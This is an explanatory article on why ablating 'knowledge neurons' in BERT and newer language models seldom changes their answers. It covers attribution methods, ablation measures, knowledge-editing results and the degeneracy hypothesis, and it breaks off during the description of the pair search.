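# Why ablating knowledge neurons changes a language model's answers so little

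## Facts, neurons and ablation: the background

Knowledge neurons are individual units inside a language model that an attribution method identifies as responsible for the model's recall of a particular fact. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, which studied BERT, a 2018 language model that fills in blanks in text. They reported that switching off a fact's knowledge neurons makes the correct answer less probable and that doubling their activity makes it more probable. But later measurements showed that the model's most probable answer tends to stay the same. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret this result, which bears on whether a model stores a fact in a particular place at all.

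Dai and colleagues write a fact as a triple of head entity, relation and tail entity, for example (Ireland, capital, Dublin). To test whether BERT knows this fact, they give it the query "The capital of Ireland is ____" and check which word it ranks first for the blank. They follow the convention that a model knows a fact if it predicts the correct answer, which is a weak sense of knowing but one that can be tested.

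### From a query to a probability

BERT first splits the query into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the BERT-base version. The vectors then pass through 12 blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP, also called a feed-forward layer), which works on each position separately. Attention can carry information from "Ireland" to the blank, and the MLP layers then process it there.

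Each layer adds its output to the vector already present at a position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "residual stream" for this running total of the original token vector and the outputs of all previous layers. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. The paper is about GPT-type models, which predict the next word, and so is most of the work on how networks respond to damage. BERT is built from the same two kinds of layer.

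At the end the model multiplies the final vector by a large matrix, the unembedding matrix, and obtains one number for every token in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only three words compete for the blank: Dublin with a logit of 6, Cork with 3 and Belfast with 2. Dublin's probability is then 0.94. If Dublin's logit falls by 1, its probability falls to 0.84 and Dublin still comes first, as it will until the logit has lost more than 3. The same loss of 1 from a starting probability of 0.5 would have brought it down to 0.27. Probability compresses changes near 0 and near 1, and the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, do not: on that scale both losses come to exactly 1.

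A flip, meaning a change in the top-ranked answer, requires the correct answer to lose its whole lead over the runner-up. An answer with a probability above one half is always ranked first, so the correct answer's probability can fall a lot without a flip.

### MLP layers as keys and values

An MLP layer consists of two matrices with a simple non-linear function between them. One can write its output as a sum over neurons:

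$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i\, v_i + b, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

Here $x$ is the input vector from the residual stream, $k_i$ is a row of the first matrix, $v_i$ is a row of the second, and $b$ is a constant. The function $f$ lets large positive inputs through and reduces negative ones to zero or nearly zero. $m_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$. It changes from one text to the next, while $k_i$ and $v_i$ stay fixed after training. If $x$ lines up with $k_i$, the activation is high and the neuron adds a large multiple of $v_i$ to the residual stream. If $v_i$ also lines up with the direction that the unembedding matrix assigns to "Dublin", the logit of "Dublin" goes up.

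BERT-base has 3,072 such neurons in each layer, four times the width of its residual stream. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives this ratio as typical.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed treating the first matrix as keys and the second as their values. They tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they retrieved the 25 training passages that activated it most and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly on the surface of the text, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes", while those in the upper layers were more often topics, such as television shows.

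The evidence on values is weaker. Geva and colleagues passed each value vector through the model's output matrix to find its top-ranked token, then compared that token with the one that followed in the key's top passage. The two matched for up to 3.5% of neurons in the upper layers and for almost none in layers 1 to 10. Random guesses would match 0.0004% of the time, so the link is real, but even in the upper layers the tokens don't match for most neurons.

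The same experiments also suggest that any one neuron has limited influence. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of examples, the layer's top token was not the top token of any of its neurons. Adding the layer's output to the residual stream usually left the stream's top prediction unchanged.

None of this requires the values to contain facts. A pattern such as "ends with a time range" is a regularity of English. Dai and colleagues went further and hypothesized that these memories store factual knowledge and that particular neurons express it. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) still describes the work on probing and editing MLPs as strong empirical evidence that they are a place where facts are stored.

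### How the attribution method finds knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues score every MLP neuron at the position of the blank, where BERT produces its answer. They do not examine what the neurons do at other positions, such as that of the word "Ireland".

Take one prompt $x$ and one neuron $w$. Let $P_x(\hat w)$ be the probability of the correct answer when the experimenter fixes the neuron's activation at $\hat w$, and let $\bar w$ be the activation that the neuron has in the ordinary run. The attribution score is

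$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P_x(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients raises a neuron's activation from zero to its ordinary value, measures how steeply the probability of "Dublin" is changing at each point, and adds up the measurements. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) devised the technique in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to attribute a network's output to its inputs. A gradient measured only at the ordinary value would miss a neuron whose influence had already levelled off by that point.

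Integrated gradients have a property called completeness. When the starting point and the end point differ in one variable only, the score of that variable equals the whole difference in output. Applied to a single neuron, the exact integral comes to

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = P_x(\bar w) - P_x(0)$$

which is the probability that the answer would lose if one switched off this neuron alone and let the rest of the network run on. So the score, as the published formula defines it, is already the outcome of a small ablation. It includes whatever later layers do in response, and a neuron whose loss they made good completely would score close to zero and drop out of the search. It also covers one neuron at a time. Nothing guarantees that the joint effect of four neurons equals the sum of their four scores.

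No one can compute the integral exactly for a network of this size, so Dai and colleagues replace it with a sum over $m = 20$ steps:

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{Attr}}(w) = \frac{\bar w}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial P_x\!\left(\tfrac{k}{m}\bar w\right)}{\partial w}$$

Twenty steps is at the low end of normal practice. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the technique's inventors found that 20 to 300 steps bring the sum within 5% of the integral.

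The scores then go through two filters. The first keeps the neurons that score above 0.2 times the highest score on each prompt. Some of these are what Dai and colleagues call false positives, neurons that contribute to the answer through grammar or vocabulary. The second filter is meant to remove them using paraphrases. They reasoned that different wordings of a fact should share the neurons that express it, but not those that respond to a turn of phrase. The wordings come from ParaRel, an expert-written collection of templates. Dai and colleagues used 34 of its relations, with an average of 8.63 templates each, which yielded 253,448 prompts for 27,738 facts.

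The second filter keeps a neuron if it appears in the coarse sets of a large enough share of a fact's prompts. Dai and colleagues start that share at 70%, then raise or lower it in steps of 5 percentage points, separately for each relation, until the relation's facts have between 2 and 5 knowledge neurons on average. The small number of neurons per fact is therefore partly their choice. If they had aimed for 20 to 50, the same scores would have produced larger sets.

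With these settings the method returned an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact, out of the 36,864 neurons in BERT-base's 12 layers, or roughly one in 9,000. Most are in the topmost layers. The fact (Ireland, capital, Dublin) has two, neuron 2141 in layer 9 and neuron 1122 in layer 10. The fact that Kuwait is in Asia has four, one of them as low as layer 6.

Some of Dai and colleagues' results support their selection of neurons. Two facts with the same relation share 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, and two facts with different relations share 0.09. When they instead selected neurons by how active they were, as a baseline, the overlaps were much larger, at 2.85 and 1.92 neurons. The knowledge neurons were also more active on relevant text. Their average activation was 0.485 on web sentences that contained both entities of a fact, with the tail entity masked, against 0.019 on sentences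 that contained only the head entity and −0.018 on random ones. The two Dublin neurons averaged 6.36 on a sentence that called Dublin the capital and largest city of Ireland, but 1.27 on one that called it an iconic destination. These results are correlations, however, and a neuron can be active whenever a text states a fact without being where the model stores it.

Other researchers have reused the method. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, kept the formula and both thresholds and searched for neurons behind grammatical agreement. An open-source replication, *knowledge neurons*, extends the search to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. Its worked example sets the first threshold at 0.3 and the required share at 50%, and one of its seven "paraphrases" for the capital of France is about where the Eiffel Tower stands, a different fact with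 the same answer. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) uses a version that measures each neuron from a reference value instead of zero, and *Truth Neurons* (2025) applies integrated gradients to attention modules as well as MLPs. Two studies of "knowledge neurons" may therefore use somewhat different rules to select them.

### Ablation, direct effect and total effect

To ablate a component is to replace its output during a run of the model and see what changes. The component may be a neuron, an attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer) or a whole layer. Three replacements are common:

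- Zero ablation puts zero in place of the output. For a neuron this removes the term $m_i v_i$ from the layer's sum.
- Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a batch of texts, so that only what is specific to the present text disappears.
- Resample ablation substitutes the output that the component had on some other prompt. Results vary a good deal with the prompt chosen, and McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, averaged over 15 of them.

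Dai and colleagues suppress a knowledge neuron by setting its activation to zero, and amplify one by doubling its activation. The value used to replace an activation can matter. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) point out that zeroing an attention head may strongly alter the size of the residual stream, which the model normalises before it computes the logits. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, zeroing one head could raise the logit of the correct word even where the head had been contributing to it. For knowledge neurons, zero ablation probably differs little from mean ablation, at least on average, because their mean activation on random text is already close to zero.

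McGrath and colleagues borrow two measures from the theory of causation. Let $Y$ be the logit of the answer, $Z$ the component under study, $z$ its ordinary output and $z'$ the replacement. Write $\mathrm{do}(\cdot)$ for setting a value by intervention, and $M = m$ for holding all the other components at the outputs they had in the intact run. Then

$$\text{total effect} = Y(\mathrm{do}(Z=z')) - Y(\mathrm{do}(Z=z))$$

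$$\text{direct effect} = Y(\mathrm{do}(Z=z',\, M=m)) - Y(\mathrm{do}(Z=z))$$

An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, because later components can change in response. The direct effect is only what the component itself adds to the answer's logit through the residual stream. For a zero ablation, the second formula gives this contribution with a minus sign, but researchers usually report the contribution itself as the direct effect.

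Consider a model with only two components, A and a later one, B. The figures for A follow an example from Rushing and Nanda.

| Run | A adds to Dublin's logit | B adds | Dublin's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| A zeroed, B held fixed | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A zeroed, B free to respond | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

A has a direct effect of 0.5, but removing it lowers Dublin's score by only 0.2. A later component changes in a way that offsets the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. An experimenter who saw only the last row would take A for a minor contributor. The total loss can also be larger than the direct effect. If B depended on A's output and fell to 0.6 without it, the total loss would be 0.9, almost twice A's direct effect. McGrath and colleagues had expected the total loss to usually be the larger of the two, because ablating a layer can also break whatever depends on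 it.

### The puzzle and four explanations

If BERT's answer to the Ireland query depended on two neurons, zeroing them should remove the answer. Dai and colleagues found that suppressing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average across the facts they tested. A confident prediction would easily remain the top answer after a drop of that size. Niu and colleagues found that suppressing the neurons for grammatical number reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between a right and a wrong form.

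The literature contains four explanations. First, the model may store a fact in several sets of neurons, each sufficient to produce the correct answer, so zeroing one set leaves the others intact. Second, later layers may compensate for the loss, as B does in the table. Third, the attribution method may return too few neurons or the wrong ones. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports that the same general-purpose routing neurons recur among the top-scoring neurons for quite different facts. Fourth, these neurons may not store the fact at all. Niu and colleagues argue that MLP weights hold patterns of word use that shift probabilities, while the rest of the network determines the answer.

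More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model. They can also be hard to tell apart, because if several sets of neurons are each sufficient to produce an answer, a search that finds only one set has also found too few neurons.

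## How much suppressing or amplifying knowledge neurons changes the answer

Whether the effect of ablating knowledge neurons counts as small depends on the measure. Some researchers report how much the probability of the correct answer changes, while others count how often the model's answer changes.

### The original test on BERT

Dai and colleagues ran the original test in 2021 on BERT-base, using facts from 34 relations, such as "place of birth" and "developer". For each relation, they averaged the change in the correct answer's probability, relative to its starting value. Suppressing the knowledge neurons lowered the probability by 29.03% on average, and amplifying them raised it by 31.17%.

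Suppressing about the same number of neurons chosen for their high activation lowered the probability of the correct answer by only 1.47%. Doubling their activations also lowered it, by 1.27%, and for the relation "developer", setting them to zero made the correct answer more probable. On web sentences that state the fact, these neurons had an average activation of 2.47, about five times that of the knowledge neurons, so zeroing them probably removed more from the residual stream. Zeroing four highly active neurons is therefore not enough to produce the 29% drop seen with knowledge neurons.

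The test is somewhat circular. The attribution score already approximates the effect of ablating one neuron, so Dai and colleagues selected neurons for having a large effect and then measured that effect, apparently on the same prompts. The average effect might be smaller on wordings that weren't used to select the neurons. *Truth Neurons* guards against a similar problem by selecting neurons on one half of its dataset and running its statistical tests on the other.

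Dai and colleagues do not report how often suppression changed BERT's top answer, or mention limiting this test to facts that BERT answers correctly. If BERT already ranked a wrong word first, suppression could not change a correct top answer to a wrong one.

### Why a lower probability seldom changes the answer

Suppose BERT gives Dublin a probability of 0.60 and Cork 0.20, with the other 0.20 spread over many words. A relative cut of 29% lowers Dublin to 0.426 and raises the total for all other words from 0.40 to 0.574. If the suppression lowers only Dublin's logit, every other word's probability grows by the same factor, 1.435, and Cork reaches about 0.29, still well below Dublin. Even if Cork gained the whole 0.174 that Dublin lost, it would have 0.374 and remain second.

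In log-odds, Dublin's loss is

$$\ln\frac{0.426}{0.574} - \ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} \approx -0.298 - 0.405 \approx -0.70$$

Since only Dublin's logit changed, it fell by this same amount. To overtake Dublin, Cork would have to start less than 0.70 logits behind, with more than $e^{-0.70}$, or about half, of Dublin's probability. With Dublin at 0.60, Cork would need about 0.30. An answer that starts above 0.67 cannot lose its lead under a shift of this size, because no runner-up could have more than 0.33.

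The same shift produces very different relative cuts at other starting points:

| Starting probability | After a log-odds shift of −0.70 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.980 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.817 | 9% |
| 0.60 | 0.426 | 29% |
| 0.20 | 0.110 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 49% |

An average relative change is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how confident the model was to begin with. For example, suppression might lower the log-odds of every fact in a relation by about 0.87, where half of the facts start at a probability of 0.99 and half at 0.05. The confident answers then lose 1.4% of their probability and the unlikely ones 57%, an average of 29%. Yet none of the confident answers flips, and the unlikely ones may never have been the model's top answers.

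Dai and colleagues published average changes for each relation but not the starting probabilities, so we can't convert their 29% figure for suppression into a single log-odds shift. Amplification raised the probability of the correct answer by 31% on average, but an answer that starts above 0.76 cannot rise that much, because its probability would exceed 1. If any facts started that high, others must have started lower and risen by more than the average, so it seems likely that BERT was unsure of many of the facts in the test.

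The worked example assumes that suppression changes only the correct answer's logit. If the same neurons also lower a competitor's logit, zeroing them raises it, so a smaller drop in the correct answer's logit is enough to change the model's answer. A neuron may instead raise the logits of both Dublin and Cork because both are Irish cities. Zeroing it would lower both logits and might hardly change the gap between them, even if Dublin lost a lot of probability to the rest of the vocabulary.

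### Agreement neurons in BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2

In 2024, Niu and colleagues counted how often a model's choice changed in tests of grammatical agreement, which suits such a count because every sentence has one right form and one specific wrong form. They took their sentences from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in a single grammatical feature. In "Carl cures ___ horses", for example, "those" is right and "that" is wrong. In BERT-base, they found one neuron for the singular determiners "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those".

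Suppressing the plural neuron lowered the probability of every plural word they tested, including words that had played no part in the search, such as "several" and "both". It also raised the probability of most singular ones. The singular neuron had a similar but weaker effect. Niu and colleagues then checked how often BERT still gave the right form a higher probability than the wrong one:

| Type of sentence | Correct before | Correct after | Fall in points |
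|---|---|---|---|
| Regular noun | 100% | 94.8% | 5.2 |
| Irregular noun | 99.5% | 96.9% | 2.6 |
| Regular noun with an adjective | 97.1% | 94.4% | 2.7 |
| Irregular noun with an adjective | 97.4% | 95.4% | 2.0 |

At least 94% of the choices were still right in every set, although the suppression brought the probabilities of the two forms closer together. Niu and colleagues conclude that the effect is not enough to overturn the model's decisions. But the number of reversals also depends on how strongly BERT preferred the right form to begin with. BERT was almost always right on these sentences, so it probably preferred the right form by a wide margin in most of them, and a substantial shift could leave its choices unchanged. The same shift would have reversed more choices on sentences where BERT was less sure. Niu and colleagues also suppressed only one neuron for each grammatical number,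 about a quarter as many as Dai's group used for an average fact.

The count can also miss changes in BERT's top answer, because it compares only two words. If suppression had moved BERT's first choice from "those" to "his" but kept "those" ahead of "that", the sentence would still count as correct.

Niu and colleagues also report changes in probability, but their formula differs from the one in the original test. They divide the change by the smaller of the two probabilities:

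$$\frac{p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}}}{\min(p_{\text{pre}},\, p_{\text{post}})}$$

For a rise, this formula gives the ordinary relative change. For a fall, it gives a larger figure because it divides by the value after the intervention, which is the smaller one. Dublin's fall from 0.60 to 0.426 is −0.174/0.426, or −41%, where the usual formula gives −29%. The fall from 0.05 to 0.025 in the table above is 49% by the usual formula and 97% by this one. This formula has the advantage of treating rises and falls alike, since a doubling counts as +100% and a halving as −100%. But a fall can now exceed 100%, and anyone who compares these charts with those for factual neurons will overestimate the effect of the grammatical ones.

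Niu and colleagues tested subject-verb agreement in two models that predict the next word. In GPT-2, suppressing the singular neurons significantly lowered the probability of singular verbs and left plural verbs almost unchanged. Suppressing the plural neurons had a stronger effect. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the effects were "less pronounced", though the paper shows them only in a chart and gives no average. They attribute this to each neuron mattering relatively less as a model grows.

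The weaker effect in LLaMA-2 may be due to the model's larger size, but the search also found fewer neurons there. For the sentences in the LLaMA-2 chart, it returned one neuron for singular verbs and three for plural ones, compared with five and ten in GPT-2. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference in effect comes from the model's size.

### Erasing relations and installing new answers

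Dai and colleagues also tried to edit BERT through its knowledge neurons. In one trial, they tried to erase four relations that often involve personal information. For each relation, they took the 20 knowledge neurons that occurred most often among its facts and set their value vectors to zero. This permanently suppressed about five times as many neurons as they had suppressed for a single fact.

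They measured the result in perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability. A perplexity of 28 corresponds to a typical probability of 1/28, and doubling the perplexity halves that probability.

| Relation erased | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change | Change for other relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1450 | 2996 | +106.6% | +1.1% |
| Country of citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | +36.7% | +4.2% |
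| Occupation | 2279 | 5202 | +128.2% | +4.3% |
| Work location | 58 | 140 | +141.2% | +10.1% |

The damage was fairly specific to the relation, but it looks smaller on a logarithmic scale, where the four increases in perplexity amount to average losses of 0.31 to 0.88 in log-probability. A loss of this size would change the top answer only if the runner-up was close. If the perplexities refer to the correct answers alone, as the set-up suggests, BERT typically gave a person's birthplace a probability below 0.1% even before suppression. For many people in the test, BERT's top answer was probably already wrong, though perplexity can't confirm this because it doesn't show which answer ranked first.

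The other trial does record that. Dai and colleagues sampled ten facts per relation that BERT had learned and tried to replace each answer with a random one of the same type, such as another city. They edited about four knowledge neurons per fact, leaving out any that 10% or more of the relation's other facts shared. To each neuron's value vector they applied

$$v_i \leftarrow v_i - \lambda_1 t + \lambda_2 t'$$

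where $t$ and $t'$ are the word embeddings (the model's vectors for single words) of the old and the new answer, $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 8$. The old answer lost its first place in 48.5% of cases, and the new one took it in 34.4%. In the remaining 14.1% a third word came out on top.

One intervention on factual knowledge neurons changed nearly half of the top answers, but it was not an ablation. After it, an active neuron adds eight times the new answer's embedding, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. This raises the new answer much more than suppression lowers the old one. Even so, just over half of the old answers remained.

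The control in this trial is also weaker than the one for suppression. Editing the same number of random neurons changed 4.7% of the answers and installed none of the intended ones. But a random neuron is probably close to inactive on most prompts, so any edit to its value vector is multiplied by an activation near zero. The comparison shows that editing neurons that are active on the prompt helps. A comparison with the high-activation neurons from the suppression test would have shown whether knowledge neurons have any further advantage.

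Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, ran the same kind of edit on two larger models, T5-XL (3 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). They mainly measured reliability, the share of edits after which the new answer ranks first. They also measured locality, the share of unrelated prompts on which the model's prediction stays the same. ZsRE and CounterFact are two standard collections of facts for editing.

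| Model | Dataset | Reliability | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XL | ZsRE | 22.51% | 16.43% |
| T5-XL | CounterFact | 47.86% | 57.10% |
| GPT-J | ZsRE | 11.34% | 90.03% |
| GPT-J | CounterFact | 1.66% | 58.28% |

Niu and colleagues cite these reliability figures, from 1.66% to 47.86%, as evidence that editing knowledge neurons has too little effect to support the idea that the neurons store facts. But an edit that removes the old answer still counts as a failure if it doesn't produce the intended new one, which is harder to do. In the Dublin example, Cork overtakes Dublin once Dublin's logit falls by $\ln(0.60/0.20)$, or 1.1, relative to Cork's. Rome starts from a probability of 0.001, so it needs a shift of $\ln(0.60/0.001)$, or 6.4 logits, to overtake Dublin, and it has to overtake Cork as well. The false answers in CounterFact also start with low scores compared with the true ones.

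The locality column suggests that some of these edits had large effects. On T5-XL and ZsRE, the model changed its prediction on more than 80% of unrelated prompts, while the intended answer came first in fewer than a quarter of cases. On GPT-J and CounterFact, the edit almost never produced the intended answer but changed about 42% of unrelated predictions. Low reliability here reflects poor targeting as much as weak effects. The edit looks simply weak only on GPT-J and ZsRE, where 90% of unrelated predictions stayed the same.

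Yao and colleagues used an existing re-implementation with its default settings for every model, and their appendix mentions both adding scaled embeddings to the value vectors and doubling the neurons' activations. It is unclear how well those defaults suit models so different from BERT, which is another reason for caution. Changing an MLP layer can install an answer in GPT-J. In the same comparison, ROME, which alters a whole MLP weight matrix instead of a few neurons, reached reliabilities above 99% on both datasets.

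### Measurements on newer models

*Truth Neurons* (2025) covers six open-weight models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. Its neurons are not specific to a fact. The search looks for neurons that favour the true over the false option across the questions of TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions that invite common misconceptions. The experimenters offered each model one true and one false answer, labelled A and B in random order, and zeroed between 35 and 655 neurons. The probability of the correct option fell by 22.10% on average. Accuracy changed as follows:

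| Model | Neurons zeroed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.67% | 58.59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 55.55% | 49.90% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.76% | 49.38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.15% | 43.31% |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 181 | 58.06% | 50.04% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 61.89% | 49.35% |

*Truth Neurons* reports that zeroing truth neurons lowered accuracy by 10.49% for the small models, 17.90% for the medium ones and 17.13% for the large ones. These are relative falls, equal to about 6, 10 and 10 percentage points. Zeroing the same number of random neurons changed accuracy by less than one point in every model.

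Point drops can mislead here as well, because guessing already scores 50% on a test with two options. Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-Nemo and OLMo-2-13B lost between 6 and 13 points, which was nearly all of their margin above chance. OLMo-2-7B lost only 1.4 points because it started barely above chance. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with four options per question, intervening on the same 655 neurons lowered its score by 22.7 points to 28.13%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

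A 22% cut can have such a large effect in a two-option test because the only other option gains nearly all of the lost probability. If options A and B hold nearly all the probability, a 22% cut lowers the correct option from 0.60 to 0.47 and raises the wrong one to about 0.53, so the answer changes. In the Dublin example, a larger cut left the answer the same because many words shared the gain. Flip rates from two-option tests and open questions are therefore not comparable, even when the change in probability is the same.

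A model that answers A every time will also score near 50% when the answer order is random, whether or not it can still tell true from false. *Truth Neurons* acknowledges that zeroing too many neurons damages a model's ability to follow instructions. It sets the selection threshold by hand for each model to avoid this damage, while also avoiding thresholds so strict that suppression has little effect. The size of the effect therefore depends partly on how the neurons were chosen.

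By 2026 several groups had measured how the damage grows as more neurons are zeroed. In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied seven open-weight models, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and 4, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1. They scored each neuron in the MLP and attention layers by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the correct answer's probability, a one-step substitute for integrated gradients. They averaged these scores over a task, such as law exams or school mathematics, and zeroed the highest-scoring neurons.

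Zeroing between 1 and 100 of the top neurons barely changed accuracy. A clear decline began somewhere between 100 and 1,000. Zeroing the top 0.5% (1,305 to 9,338 neurons, depending on the model) reduced accuracy to nearly zero in most cases, whereas zeroing the same number of random neurons mostly did much less harm. Four neurons in BERT-base would be proportional to about 190 in Qwen3-14B, near the lower end of the range where the decline begins. Effects may not scale in proportion to model size, but from this curve one would expect small sets to have small effects.

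The near-zero scores reflect more than a loss of the relevant knowledge. PIQA, one of the seven tasks, offers two options per question, so a model that answered without knowing anything would get about half of them right. Qwen3-8B fell from 78.78% to 0.0%, so it must have stopped producing valid answers or, implausibly, chosen the wrong one every time. In both Qwen3 models, zeroing the neurons for one task also lowered scores on nearly all the other tasks. Onami and colleagues found that 316 of the 5,529 top neurons in Qwen3-8B were common to all seven tasks. When they spared these shared neurons and zeroed only the rest of a task's neurons, the damage was largely confined to that task.

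*RACE* (2026) shows a similar curve for programming in Qwen3-4B, using neurons that its own selection measure links to code. The left column gives the percentage of MLP neurons suppressed in each layer.

| Suppressed per layer | HumanEval+ accuracy | MBPP+ accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.54% | 82.28% |
| 0.10% | 82.93% | 75.93% |
| 0.25% | 75.61% | 64.29% |
| 0.50% | 40.24% | 59.26% |
| 0.75% | 23.17% | 33.86% |
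| 1.00% | 1.22% | 3.17% |

HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so the first drop is a single problem. The later drops are steep, and programming tests magnify small effects because a program needs many correct tokens in a row. If suppression flipped 1% of the tokens that matter, and a program had 100 of them, only about 37% of programs would have no errors. The same flip rate on one-word factual questions would lower accuracy by 1 point.

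Masking a handful of neurons can severely damage a model that has hundreds of thousands. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) searched 21 models of up to 72 billion parameters for the neurons whose loss does the most overall damage. Masking three neurons in Gemma-7B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 9.98 to $6.25 \times 10^{21}$, an average loss of about 48 in log-probability per token. Masking four in Llama-3.2-3B raised it from 13.36 to about 379,000. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) reports that masking a set of "keystone" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B degrades general knowledge, mathematics and programming together, while random ablation has to remove close to 10% of all neurons to do the same. Such damage doesn't show where a particular fact is stored, because the model loses its other abilities too. But it does show that the small number of knowledge neurons cannot alone explain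 why ablating them has so little effect.

Larger sets can also have strong effects that are more selective. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) studied Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.5 models to find the components that change a model's answer when the prompt contains a "not". Restoring 256 selected neurons raised the log-probability of the original answer by 4.05 and lowered that of the alternative by 2.47, shifting the gap between them by about 6.5. On the same scale, suppression in the Dublin example shifted the odds by 0.70. A shift of 6.5 is enough for an answer to overtake a rival several hundred times as probable. To make prompts comparable, the paper also divides the shift by a reference value. On this normalised measure, the selected neurons shifted the gap by 24.7% and matched random neurons shifted it by 0.1%. In Gemma 3-4B the figures were 22.0% and −0.3%. A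 log-probability gap can be compared directly with the original answer's lead, unlike an average relative change such as the 29% for BERT.

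## The explanation that several neuron sets hold the same fact

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, proposed that language models hold some facts in several sets of neurons at once. They describe a fact with ten knowledge neurons. Suppressing neurons 1 and 2 does not significantly lower the probability of the correct answer, and neither does suppressing neurons 3, 4 and 5. Suppressing all five together lowers it greatly. Chen and colleagues infer that both sets hold the fact and that either one is enough for the model to recall it.

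If several neuron sets hold the same fact, suppressing about four neurons would have little effect. This would also explain why accuracy in newer models barely changes at first and later collapses as more neurons are suppressed. Other neurons could replace the first ones suppressed, and accuracy would begin to collapse once no complete set was left.

### Redundancy and degeneracy

A redundant component is a spare copy, which one can delete without any loss as long as the other copy works. Chen and colleagues think that knowledge neurons are different. They borrow the term "degeneracy" from biology, where it describes different structures that perform the same function but also have functions of their own. In a follow-up, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, give the example of two sets of neurons that both hold the fact that Delta was the dominant variant of COVID-19.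 Set A also holds the capital of China, and set B the capital of the United States. If that is right, deleting either set does some damage, but to a different fact:

| Suppressed | If A and B are redundant | If A and B are degenerate |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing lost | Capital of China lost |
| B | Nothing lost | Capital of the United States lost |
| A and B | COVID-19 variant lost | All three facts lost |

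Testing only the COVID-19 fact gives the same result in both columns. Telling them apart requires a test on other facts, and neither paper reports one for its degenerate neurons. Their formal definitions don't mention other facts either. The overlap that Dai's group found between facts with the same relation offers some indirect support, since it means that many knowledge neurons serve more than one fact. But the distinction matters little for explaining the small effects of ablation, because either kind of overlap would protect the fact under test.

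### The search for pairs

The 2023 paper defines degeneracy with two thresholds. Let $N$ be all the knowledge neurons found for a fact, and let $P(X)$ be the probability of the correct answer when the neurons in $X$ are active and the rest of $N$ is suppressed. A set $D$ of these neurons is degenerate if

$$P(N) - P(N \setminus S) \le T_{\text{low}} \quad \text{for every proper subset } S \subsetneq D$$

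$$P(N) - P(N \setminus D) > T_{\text{high}}$$

Suppressing a proper subset of $D$, meaning any part short of the whole, may lower the probability by at most $T_{\text{low}}$, while suppressing all of $D$ must lower it by more than $T_{\text{high}}$. The researchers choose both thresholds in advance, but the paper does not give their values.

Checking every subset soon becomes impractical. A fact with 10 knowledge neurons has 1,023 non-empty subsets, and one with 20 has more than a million, each of which needs its own run of the model. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that every degenerate set consists of exactly two neurons, which leaves 45 pairs to check for 10 neurons and 190 for 20. The search has three steps:

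1. Find the fact's knowledge neurons with AMIG, the group's own version of integrated gradients.
2. Suppress each neuron alone and keep those whose loss costs no more than $T_{\text{low}}$.
3. Suppress every pair of the remaining neurons and record a pair as degenerate if its loss costs more than $T_{\text{high}}$.

Testing only pairs can miss stronger forms of overlap. If any one of three neurons were enough to recall a fact, the model could still recall it with two of them suppressed, so no pair would pass the last step.

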